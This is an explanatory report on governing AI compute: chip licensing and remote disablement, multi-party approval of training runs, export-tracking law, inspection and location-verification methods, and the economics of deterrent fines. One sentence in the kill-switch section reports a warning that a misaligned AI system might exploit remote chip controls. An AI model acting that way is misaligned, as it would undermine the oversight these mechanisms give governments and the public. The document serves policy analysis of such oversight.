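The more robust designs for disabling a chip remotely let it run only while it keeps receiving authorisation. The authority disables the chip by withholding the next authorisation, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. A chip could instead be designed to shut down when it receives and verifies a signed stop command, but an owner who expects the command can disconnect the chip from the network and keep computing.

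The simplest method is to refuse a firmware licence to particular chips, such as those missing from a warehouse at inspection. Other designs make the refusal harder to get around. Ansari describes a chip with thousands of tiny security blocks, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it introduces faults that make the chip useless. In another design, a sealed enclosure detects tampering and permanently disables the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

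A chip can also be designed to slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. In RAND's version of offline licensing, it falls to 1 per cent of its performance, so a 145-day training run would take about 40 years. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls for continuous control, in which a chip normally runs at full speed and slows only when needed.

An authority needs a reason to single out a chip. Failure to prove the chip's location could be one, but most evidence of a forbidden training run would have to come from outside the chip. Disabling the chips also does not affect a model whose weights the developer has already copied elsewhere.

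### Several keys for one training run

Sastry and colleagues also consider requiring several key-holders to approve a large training run. These might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The developer would describe the planned run to them, and each would assess the risk and sign if satisfied. The chips would check for the required signatures and would not start the job without them. Sastry and colleagues compare this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open them.

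This design comes closest to checking the purpose of a run, but it relies on the developer to describe the run accurately. It can't stop runs too small to need approval. The key-holders also need details that a developer may regard as trade secrets. Cryptographic proofs might one day let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing other details about it.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers accepting a licence from any one of a set of governments, or requiring a majority or all of them to sign. If k of n key-holders must sign, a thief needs k keys to forge an approval, and n − k + 1 refusals block a run. With five governments, the options look like this:

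| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge approval | Refusals needed to block a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, the most permissive government sets the policy for everyone. If all five must sign, any of them can veto every large run, including for reasons unrelated to safety.

### How far the engineering has come

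Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, sorted by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce rules. Enforcement can be proactive, preventing a violation, or reactive, imposing consequences after someone detects one. A chip that won't start without a licence is proactive, and withholding a renewal from a known violator is reactive. Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale of readiness:

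| Readiness | Ways to enforce rules |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers refusing access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Limits on cluster networks imposed outside the chip; comprehensive controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| Speculative | Networking limits inside the chip; multi-party control of training runs |

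Ansari classes multi-party control as verification, and rates the politics of remote disablement as speculative too. The measures that authorities can already deploy all work from outside the chip.

Petrie's estimate of one year looks optimistic beside these ratings because it assumes a lower standard of security. It is for a minimal firmware version that is open to physical attack. Ansari also thinks licensing could be built soon on the security features of today's commercial chips, and gives the lower rating only to versions that could withstand a determined state that has the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them.

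*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips are a problem throughout that period. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year and all new chips require licences. After four years, unlicensed chips make up a sixteenth of the total, but all of the original stock is still there except what has worn out. If that stock was 15.7 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure, a cluster the size of the one Marram rented, 20,000 H100s, is about 0.13 per cent of it. Petrie suggests making updates to old chips a condition of the owner's warranty or of favourable treatment in future export decisions.

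### The kill-switch dispute

Nearly every version of these limits would need Nvidia's cooperation, which the company has publicly refused. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," it wrote in August 2025 (Law 2025, *NVIDIA*). Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

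NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a disabling function would help hackers, and notes that the company's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined users' trust.

An offline licence only partly resembles the kill switch Nvidia describes. The owner knows about the licence and loads it, and it gives nobody access to the owner's data. A thief with the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips but couldn't switch off anyone else's. An attacker who blocked renewals could halt honest data centres, but only once their current licences ran out. With a stop command, a stolen key might be enough to shut down many chips at once. An expiring licence is therefore safer than a kill switch, though it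 still adds a risk that ordinary chips don't have. Sastry and colleagues warn that even a misaligned AI system might exploit remote controls, and would reserve them for cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

The danger to scanners is easier to reduce. Regulators could limit the requirement to chips in large data centres, or let unlicensed chips perform a basic set of safe tasks. Manufacturers already sell chips that withhold some functions. Petrie notes that Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, and Ansari compares RAND's scheme to Intel On Demand, which locks and unlocks processor features. These products show that selective limits are practical, but manufacturers didn't design those limits to resist a hostile government.

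Buyers' loss of trust is harder to address. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends exempting chips with approved security and governance features from new export restrictions. That is a good offer to a buyer who would otherwise get no American chips. It may mean little to the Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia over only a suspicion and has since held back imports of H200s that the US government had approved. Buyers who can turn to Chinese chips may do so, which would put them outside the licensing system.

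The legitimate key-holder could also abuse its power. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". Its holder could withhold renewals from an ally during a trade dispute or from a company that criticises the government. Requiring several governments to sign would make this harder. Sastry and colleagues also want statutory limits on what regulators may demand, protection for whistle-blowers and a review of the controls at least once a year. Such rules bind a government only as long as its own courts and legislature enforce them.

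### Legal limits

It is unsettled whether the US government could force a company to build or activate such a mechanism. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, Lawfare, 2024) points to the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the demand in court, but the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before a judge could hear the case. The same question could arise if the government ordered Nvidia to write and sign new firmware for chips it had already sold.

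Privacy law is another obstacle. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information secure and what they would be allowed to collect. They suggest collecting only a few critical items, such as snapshots of the model weights or whether a run has passed a compute threshold, and no training data. Snapshots of the weights are sensitive because a thief could use them to run the model. Petrie's licence is less intrusive because it can work with little more than the chips' identity numbers, but this also means it can't be used to distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one.

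The system would need the consent of foreign governments that may see it as a tool of American power. France's AI Commission said that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance. Bernabei and colleagues note that eleven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and a working treaty for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ansari cites an estimate that developing and spreading the chips would take five and a half to eight years. The hardware could therefore be ready before governments agree on who should control the keys.

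## Finding violations, and finding them in time

Someone has to find out that a customer is breaking a rule before a regulator can refuse to renew a chip's licence, a cloud provider can disconnect the customer, or a court can impose a fine. The court has more time, because it can punish a training run that ended last year, whereas the regulator and the cloud provider can only stop a run before it ends.

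Investigators need to know where the chips are, who holds them, and what they are computing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, group ten checking methods under these three questions and think each method could be working within about a year.

| Question | Method | Effectiveness | In use already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Tracing shipping and sales documents | Low | Similar methods are |
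| Where? | On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| Where? | Video inspections with fixed cameras | Medium | Similar methods are |
| Where? | Live video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Similar methods are |
| Where? | Random return requests | High | No |
| Where? | Delay-based location checks | High | No |
| Who? | Enhanced KYC checks | Medium | Yes |
| Who? | Audits of sellers' KYC checks | Medium | Similar methods are |
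| What? | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low | Similar methods are |
| What? | Audits of the compute a cloud provider supplies | Medium | No |

A method rated "high" is hard to evade for state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell companies and smuggling brokers. A sophisticated actor can get round a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one can defeat a "low" method alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not test results. Some look generous, since the two authors rate site inspections and delay-based checks "high" but describe ways to fool both. No method for finding out what chips compute gets a "high" rating, although a ban on certain training runs depends on knowing this.

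### Inspecting a sample

In an on-site inspection, inspectors compare the serial numbers of some of the chips with official records. These records are a weak point because licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, not how many are in the building today, and most buyers have no legal duty to keep an inventory.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre should hold 20,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 5 per cent, are missing. A randomly chosen chip has a 95 per cent chance of being in its place, so the chance that 59 chosen chips are all in place is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. An inspector who looks for 59 chips therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. For a given share of missing chips, the sample needed barely depends on the size of the data centre, as long as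 the sample is a small part of the total.

That assumes the inspector notices every gap. More generally, if a share m of the chips is missing and the inspector notices a gap with probability q, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − mq)^n.

If half the gaps pass inspection because the operator has filled them with convincing dummies, q is 0.5 and P falls to about 78 per cent. The inspector would have to check 119 chips to get P back to 95 per cent. Small thefts are harder to find. If only 100 of the 20,000 chips are missing, a sample of 59 finds a gap about 26 per cent of the time even when q is 1, and the inspector would have to check 598 chips to reach 95 per cent.

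The formula also assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of spotting each dummy, which is often wrong. If all the dummies come from the same workshop, an inspector who accepts one will probably accept them all. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the forgery is good enough to fool the inspector every time. Then checking 59 chips gives about a 48 per cent chance of detection, and no larger sample can raise it above 50 per cent. This is a realistic worry, since prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. In such cases, a better test helps more than a larger sample. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs, and note that a powered-on chip could prove its identity cryptographically.

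Remote video is cheaper but gives a dishonest operator more control over what inspectors see. The operator could even replace the camera feed with AI-generated video. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, and by using cameras that digitally sign their footage.

In a random return request, BIS picks serial numbers and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it difficult for an owner who has moved a chip to another country to bring it back in time. For the data centre with 20,000 chips, sending in a sample of 59 would be a modest burden. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which the operator had to replace about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the 20,000-chip site would already be replacing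 about 90 chips a year. BIS would need a central register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

### What a signal's travel time proves

A delay-based check needs no visitor. It uses a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and returns it.
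3. The landmark verifies the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the round trip took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip took t milliseconds, the signal had at most t/2 for each direction, so the chip's distance d from the landmark is at most

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres.

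If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. That rules out China, whose nearest part is almost 2,000 kilometres away. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, so the check can no longer rule out southern China. The delay doesn't prove that the chip is there, because a busy network can also slow an answer. Each landmark's answer time puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

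An owner can delay an answer but cannot send it before the question arrives. Added delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, which itself looks suspicious, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out. The more serious form of cheating is to make a distant chip seem near. Avellar and Grunewald mention unusually fast private connections, which help a cheat if the inspector has assumed ordinary internet speeds, and attacks on the landmark servers. An inspector can reduce the first risk by using the physical limit on signal speed in the calculation, but this enlarges the circle in which the chip could be.

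Chips in a crate or a warehouse can't respond to the check, so it misses diversion on the way to the data centre until the chips fail to appear where they should. A new owner can also keep stolen chips offline, so the authority has to treat a missing response as a failed check and follow it up.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year.

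### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks of this kind for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

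The June version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or another country the department names. It need not be inside the chip, and the options include periodic on-site audits, regular confirmation by a reliable company that it still controls all the chips, and delay-based location checks. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

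Several limits in the text reflect the dispute over kill switches. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, any physical change to the hardware, or a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States. It could therefore help show where exported chips are and who has them, but it would reveal little about what they compute. Because the duty begins when someone exports or transfers a chip, it also appears to exclude chips that were delivered earlier and stay where they are.

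Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic". Owners who know when an inspector is coming can move evidence beforehand, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the deadlines. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the first requirements, half as long as the later versions. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The duty to report problems also became weaker. In the March text, the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS when a check fails, but in the June text it "may include" one.

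In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

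Nvidia's actions have since supported Foster on the narrow technical point. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses server data and message delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This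 is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

It is harder to know how well the checks would work on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat them. Trade associations want somebody to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls that demand a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale before deploying it. That is true, but the associations also have a point, because a test on 100,000 chips with cooperative owners shows little about whether smugglers could defeat the checks. Starting with high-risk countries would be a better test, and the June text lets the department vary the requirements by region.

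In December the measure came close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion in the defence bill. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the bill, which contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. It also quotes a former White House official who reads the bill as requiring licences for remote access to AI chips. That would put part of the November cloud rule into statute. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect.

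### Who holds the chips

A chip can remain where the seller delivered it and still serve a forbidden customer. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass from server builders to a few large distributors and then to many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know about it or deliberately avoid finding out. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking every chip through this chain is impractical. They would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

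Under the proposed KYC audits, an accredited auditor would review whether the seller had identified a customer's real owners, screened them against sanctions lists and resolved any warning signs. Software at BIS would then compare these reports with export licences and shipping records, and flag any large customer without a report. This could expose a seller who skips these checks, but not a genuine company whose owners pass screening and that secretly buys for somebody else. BIS also has no system for accrediting auditors yet.

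Nvidia has begun to ask some of these questions itself. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each needs before it allocates any chips. The lists could show Nvidia which companies intend to rent its chips, but not what they will train.

### What the chips compute

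For rented chips, an auditor can estimate how many operations a customer has performed from the provider's billing records. The estimate depends on the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which the provider may have to guess. Suppose the provider assumes 40 per cent for a customer renting 20,000 H100s, but the chips achieve 50 per cent. The customer reaches 10^26 operations after 116 days, when the provider's estimate is 8 × 10^25. An authority would need to allow a margin for such errors.

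Billing records don't reveal the content of a job. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what large numbers of chips have been training without constantly watching them:

1. From time to time, each chip's firmware saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the settings, the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
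3. An inspector takes snapshots from a sample of chips and asks the developer which run each belongs to.
4. The inspector retrains short stretches of that run, starting from one saved copy of the weights, and confirms that the result matches the next copy and fits the snapshot.

A snapshot that matches no record is evidence of a hidden training run. If retraining confirms the record, the inspector can count the operations and check whether the developer followed rules about data or methods. The retraining could take place on computers both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets.

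Large runs are easy to catch this way because they leave traces on many chips. Suppose a company uses 5,000 of its 20,000 chips for a secret run, and each of the 5,000 has saved a snapshot. An inspector who reads just 11 chips at random has about a 96 per cent chance of including one from the run. Detecting a false record takes more work. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked 5 per cent of them, the inspector again needs a sample of 59, and retraining those stretches uses about 6 per cent of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, the check would take 6 × 10^24, more than half the EU's threshold for a high-impact model.

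Two papers have since addressed weak points in the retraining step. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for whether a model really learned from the data its developer declares. One test relies on a model briefly remembering the data it has just seen better than other data. The tests caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained. The other weak point is that rounding makes the same training produce slightly different weights on different chips, so an inspector has to tolerate small mismatches, which a forger can exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the mismatches by recording how the original run rounded its numbers. This method reproduced training exactly on different types of Nvidia chip, but the largest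 model tested had 117 million weights, about 600 times fewer than Covenant-72B.

Shavit's idea has become a standard part of proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include rerunning declared work. Four also include devices outside the chip, for example to measure its power use and network traffic. These devices might cover older chips that lack suitable security features, but whether they can cover every case is an open question.

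### Data centres nobody has declared

Inspectors can sample chips or read their snapshots only at known sites. The early system of international nuclear inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute agreement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, because a smaller hidden site is harder to tell from an ordinary building. The other two tasks remain feasible for longer because inspectors can monitor each known chip however small the limit is, and few factories make new ones.

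Cooling equipment reveals a large site. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description with the time each site would need to perform 10^25 operations at 40 per cent efficiency.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 290 days |
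| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable, primarily by satellite, unless their operators deliberately conceal them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. Electricity records are also more useful for finding large sites. A utility can readily spot a steady 10-megawatt load, though it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A site with 100 chips is harder to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity.

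The 10,000 figure affects how strict a rule can be. One of the eight proposals would set an absolute limit of 10^24 operations, which a hidden site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach in 29 days; 10^25 operations would take it 290 days. That proposal would also require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so monitoring would have to rely on sales records, informants and chip tracking.

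Concealment makes even large sites uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an adversary who actively hides a facility could keep 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents out of sight, although 100,000 would be difficult. They use chip counts to estimate how much hardware could be hidden at all:

| AI chips worldwide | Millions |
|---|---|
| All chips in the count | 20.2 |
| With a known owning company | 15.7 |
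| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 |
| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 |

Investigators could probably trace many of the last two groups as well, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 50 clusters of the size Marram rented. These counts come from Epoch AI, which elsewhere puts the world's total stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so they are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The chips' owners are much easier to find than their locations. Epoch AI has traced 78 per cent of the chips to a company, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent. It looked only for big, visible sites, so a thorough search would find more.

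The evidence for the 10,000 threshold is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one open analysis, in which a classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contains almost no information about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, say little about how well concealment works and do not consider legal obstacles to inspection.

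Tracking new chips would gradually make the search easier, because inspectors would only have to find the older ones. But better algorithms make those old chips more useful while they last.

### A high detection rate can still be too late

Suppose Marram plans a forbidden run of 90 days at a known data centre, and the authority inspects the site once a year on a random date. The chance that the inspection falls within the run is 90/365, or about 25 per cent. If an inspector who arrives during the run recognises it 90 per cent of the time, the authority can stop it in about 22 per cent of cases.

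The same inspections look far more useful for punishment. If the chips keep snapshots or the company keeps records that it can't safely destroy, an inspector can find evidence of the run after it is over. If each yearly visit has a 90 per cent chance of exposing the run and their errors are independent, two visits have a 99 per cent chance. Marram would almost certainly be held accountable for the run, but probably only after it had finished the model.

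More frequent visits make detection more likely. With a visit every 30 days, three fall within the run, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. However, a fixed schedule lets Marram prepare for each visit, which is Rehman's objection to periodic inspections. If the authority instead picks twelve random dates over the year, the chance of catching the run in progress drops to about 95 per cent, because some visits may be close together and leave a long gap.

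After discovering a violation, inspectors may need a laboratory analysis, a court order or another government's help before anyone turns off the machines. If this takes 45 days, they can stop the run before it finishes only if they visit during its first half.

| Inspections | Run stopped if the authority acts at once | Run stopped if action takes 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| One random date a year | 22% | 11% |
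| Twelve random dates a year | 95% | 76% |
| Every 30 days, if Marram can't prepare | 99.9% | about 95% |

For a single annual visit, the delay halves the chance of success. With twelve visits, some delay is tolerable, but BIS is short of staff and money, and Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too labour-intensive for routine use. They would inspect only high-risk exports and cases where checks that need less labour reveal problems.

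The cheaper checks might not catch Marram's run in time. A delay-based check could run every hour, but throughout the run it would correctly show that the chips were at their authorised address. The compute audits would measure the run itself, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers report only twice a year. A 90-day run that began on 1 January would end on 31 March, and a report on the first half of the year would arrive about three months later. Monthly reports, or an automatic alert when a customer passes half the legal limit, would give the authority time to step in.

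Cameras and equipment that continuously measures power and network traffic could shorten the wait further at a declared data centre, but the authority can't install them at a hidden one until it has found the building.

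## How likely and how large a penalty must be to deter

Two yearly inspections would almost certainly expose Marram's 90-day run, but probably only after Marram had finished the model. The inspections could still have deterred Marram from starting the run if it had expected the punishment to cost more than the model would earn.

### The deterrence condition

The standard analysis comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which he first published in 1968, people offend when they expect to benefit more from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. An encyclopaedia entry, *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), works through the simplest case. Let g be the violator's gain, p the probability of punishment and f the fine. A risk-neutral violator treats a 20 per cent chance of losing $5 billion like a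 certain loss of $1 billion, and so breaks the rule if

g > p × f.

The product p × f is the expected sanction. To deter the violation, the fine has to be larger than g/p.

Suppose a forbidden run is worth $1 billion to Marram. The fine it would take to deter Marram rises quickly as punishment becomes less likely:

| Chance of punishment | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion |
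| 20% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |

If the law caps the fine at $10 million and the chance of punishment is 20 per cent, the expected sanction is at most $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of Marram's $1 billion gain. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would be at most 1 per cent of the gain.

In the table, Marram keeps the $1 billion even when the authority punishes it. If the authority can also confiscate the gain, a further fine of just over $4 billion is enough to deter Marram at a 20 per cent chance of punishment, because the total loss is then just over $5 billion.

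The chance of punishment can be only 20 per cent even when detection is quite good. If the authority discovers half of all forbidden runs, can prove who was responsible for 80 per cent of those, and wins half of its cases, it punishes one run in five. Better inspections raise only the share of runs discovered.

### Pricing a harm or banning an act

Economists often base the penalty on the harm an act does rather than on the violator's gain. If an act causes harm h and the chance of being fined is p, Polinsky and Shavell's optimal fine is h/p, a formula that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The expected fine is then p × h/p = h, so people commit the act only when they gain more than others lose.

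If a training run has an expected harm of $300 million and a 20 per cent chance of being punished, the fine should be $1.5 billion. A developer who would gain $200 million from the run stays away, while one who would gain $1 billion goes ahead and expects to pay $300 million. The fine works as a price, and on this theory the second developer is right to go ahead because the run produces $700 million more benefit than harm.

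A ban, by contrast, aims to stop everyone from doing the act, even those willing to pay the fine. A footnote in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) notes that some writers would not count a wrongdoer's gain as a benefit to society. If it doesn't count, society would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, and so a higher fine and a higher chance of detection. Complete deterrence requires a fine above g/p for the developer with the most to gain.

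For a catastrophic risk, a fine that outweighs the developer's gain can be more achievable than one based on the harm. If a run has an expected harm of $1 trillion and a 20% chance of being punished, the h/p rule (harm divided by the probability of punishment) calls for a fine of $5 trillion, which no company could pay. A fine of just over $5 billion would be enough to deter a developer who would gain $1 billion.

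But the authority has to estimate the gain, and it will often be wrong. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell 2003) gives the example of an act that brings a gain of $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If a court tries to take away the gain but estimates it at $950, the offender still comes out $50 ahead. In Marram's case, an authority that put the gain at $900 million would set the fine at $4.5 billion, and Marram would still expect to gain $100 million. A developer who believes that the first company to build a certain kind of model will dominate the whole market may value the run at $100 billion, and deterring it would take a fine of $500 billion.

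### What the laws allow

Of the three best-known laws on advanced models, the EU's AI Act has the highest maximum fine, at the greater of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature originally passed.

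In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much harsher penalties. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause on other advanced development until a new federal regulator has set rules. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* explains that companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning they would be shut down and legally dissolved. People could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

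| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it outweighs at a 20% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €3 million or 0.6% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison | A fifth of the company's value, plus the effect of prison |

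The comparison is a little unfair because none of the three enacted laws bans a training run. They punish failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting an incident. A developer who would save $150,000 by skipping a report has good reason to file it, even under California's cap. But if the report would delay a product worth $1 billion, a fine at that cap would hardly deter the developer. A legislature that added a ban on certain runs to one of the state laws would also have to rewrite the penalties.

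The EU's percentage works better against large companies. A fine of three per cent of turnover reaches $5 billion for a company with a turnover of about $167 billion, so the Act could in principle deter a technology company of that size from a violation worth $1 billion. A small company risks a fine of only €15 million.

The threat of dissolution also deters large companies more than small ones. A company worth $500 billion would risk an expected loss of $100 billion, far more than the run is worth. A start-up worth $4 billion would risk an expected loss of $800 million, and on these numbers it would still go ahead.

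### Why fines can't simply go up

Becker argued for the highest possible fine because detection costs money, while a fine only moves money from the violator to the state. A 2 per cent chance of losing $50 billion deters a risk-neutral company just as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing $5 billion, but requires far fewer inspectors. This approach has several problems.

A company can't pay more than it has, whatever the statute says. Suppose Marram has assets of $800 million. A 20 per cent chance of punishment then means an expected loss of at most $160 million. If the authority can also seize the finished model, worth $1 billion, Marram has $1.8 billion to lose, and the chance of punishment has to exceed 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent, before the run stops being profitable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) lists this inability to pay, known as judgment-proofness, among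 the main reasons why companies take too little care, along with the hope of a government bailout. A company can also place a risky project in a subsidiary that owns very little. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore make the parent company pay whatever part of a fine the subsidiary can't.

A fine deters less the later it is due. A company that wants a 20 per cent annual return on its money treats $5 billion due in five years as about $2 billion today. To deter as much as an immediate $5 billion fine, the delayed fine would have to be $12.4 billion. Appeals against large fines can easily take five years, and a developer who thinks the next two years will decide who leads the market may give little thought to a fine due after that.

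Courts also make mistakes, and both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. If a court acquits a guilty company with probability ε_A and convicts an innocent one with probability ε_C, Polinsky and Shavell's condition for committing the violation becomes

g > p × (1 − ε_A − ε_C) × f.

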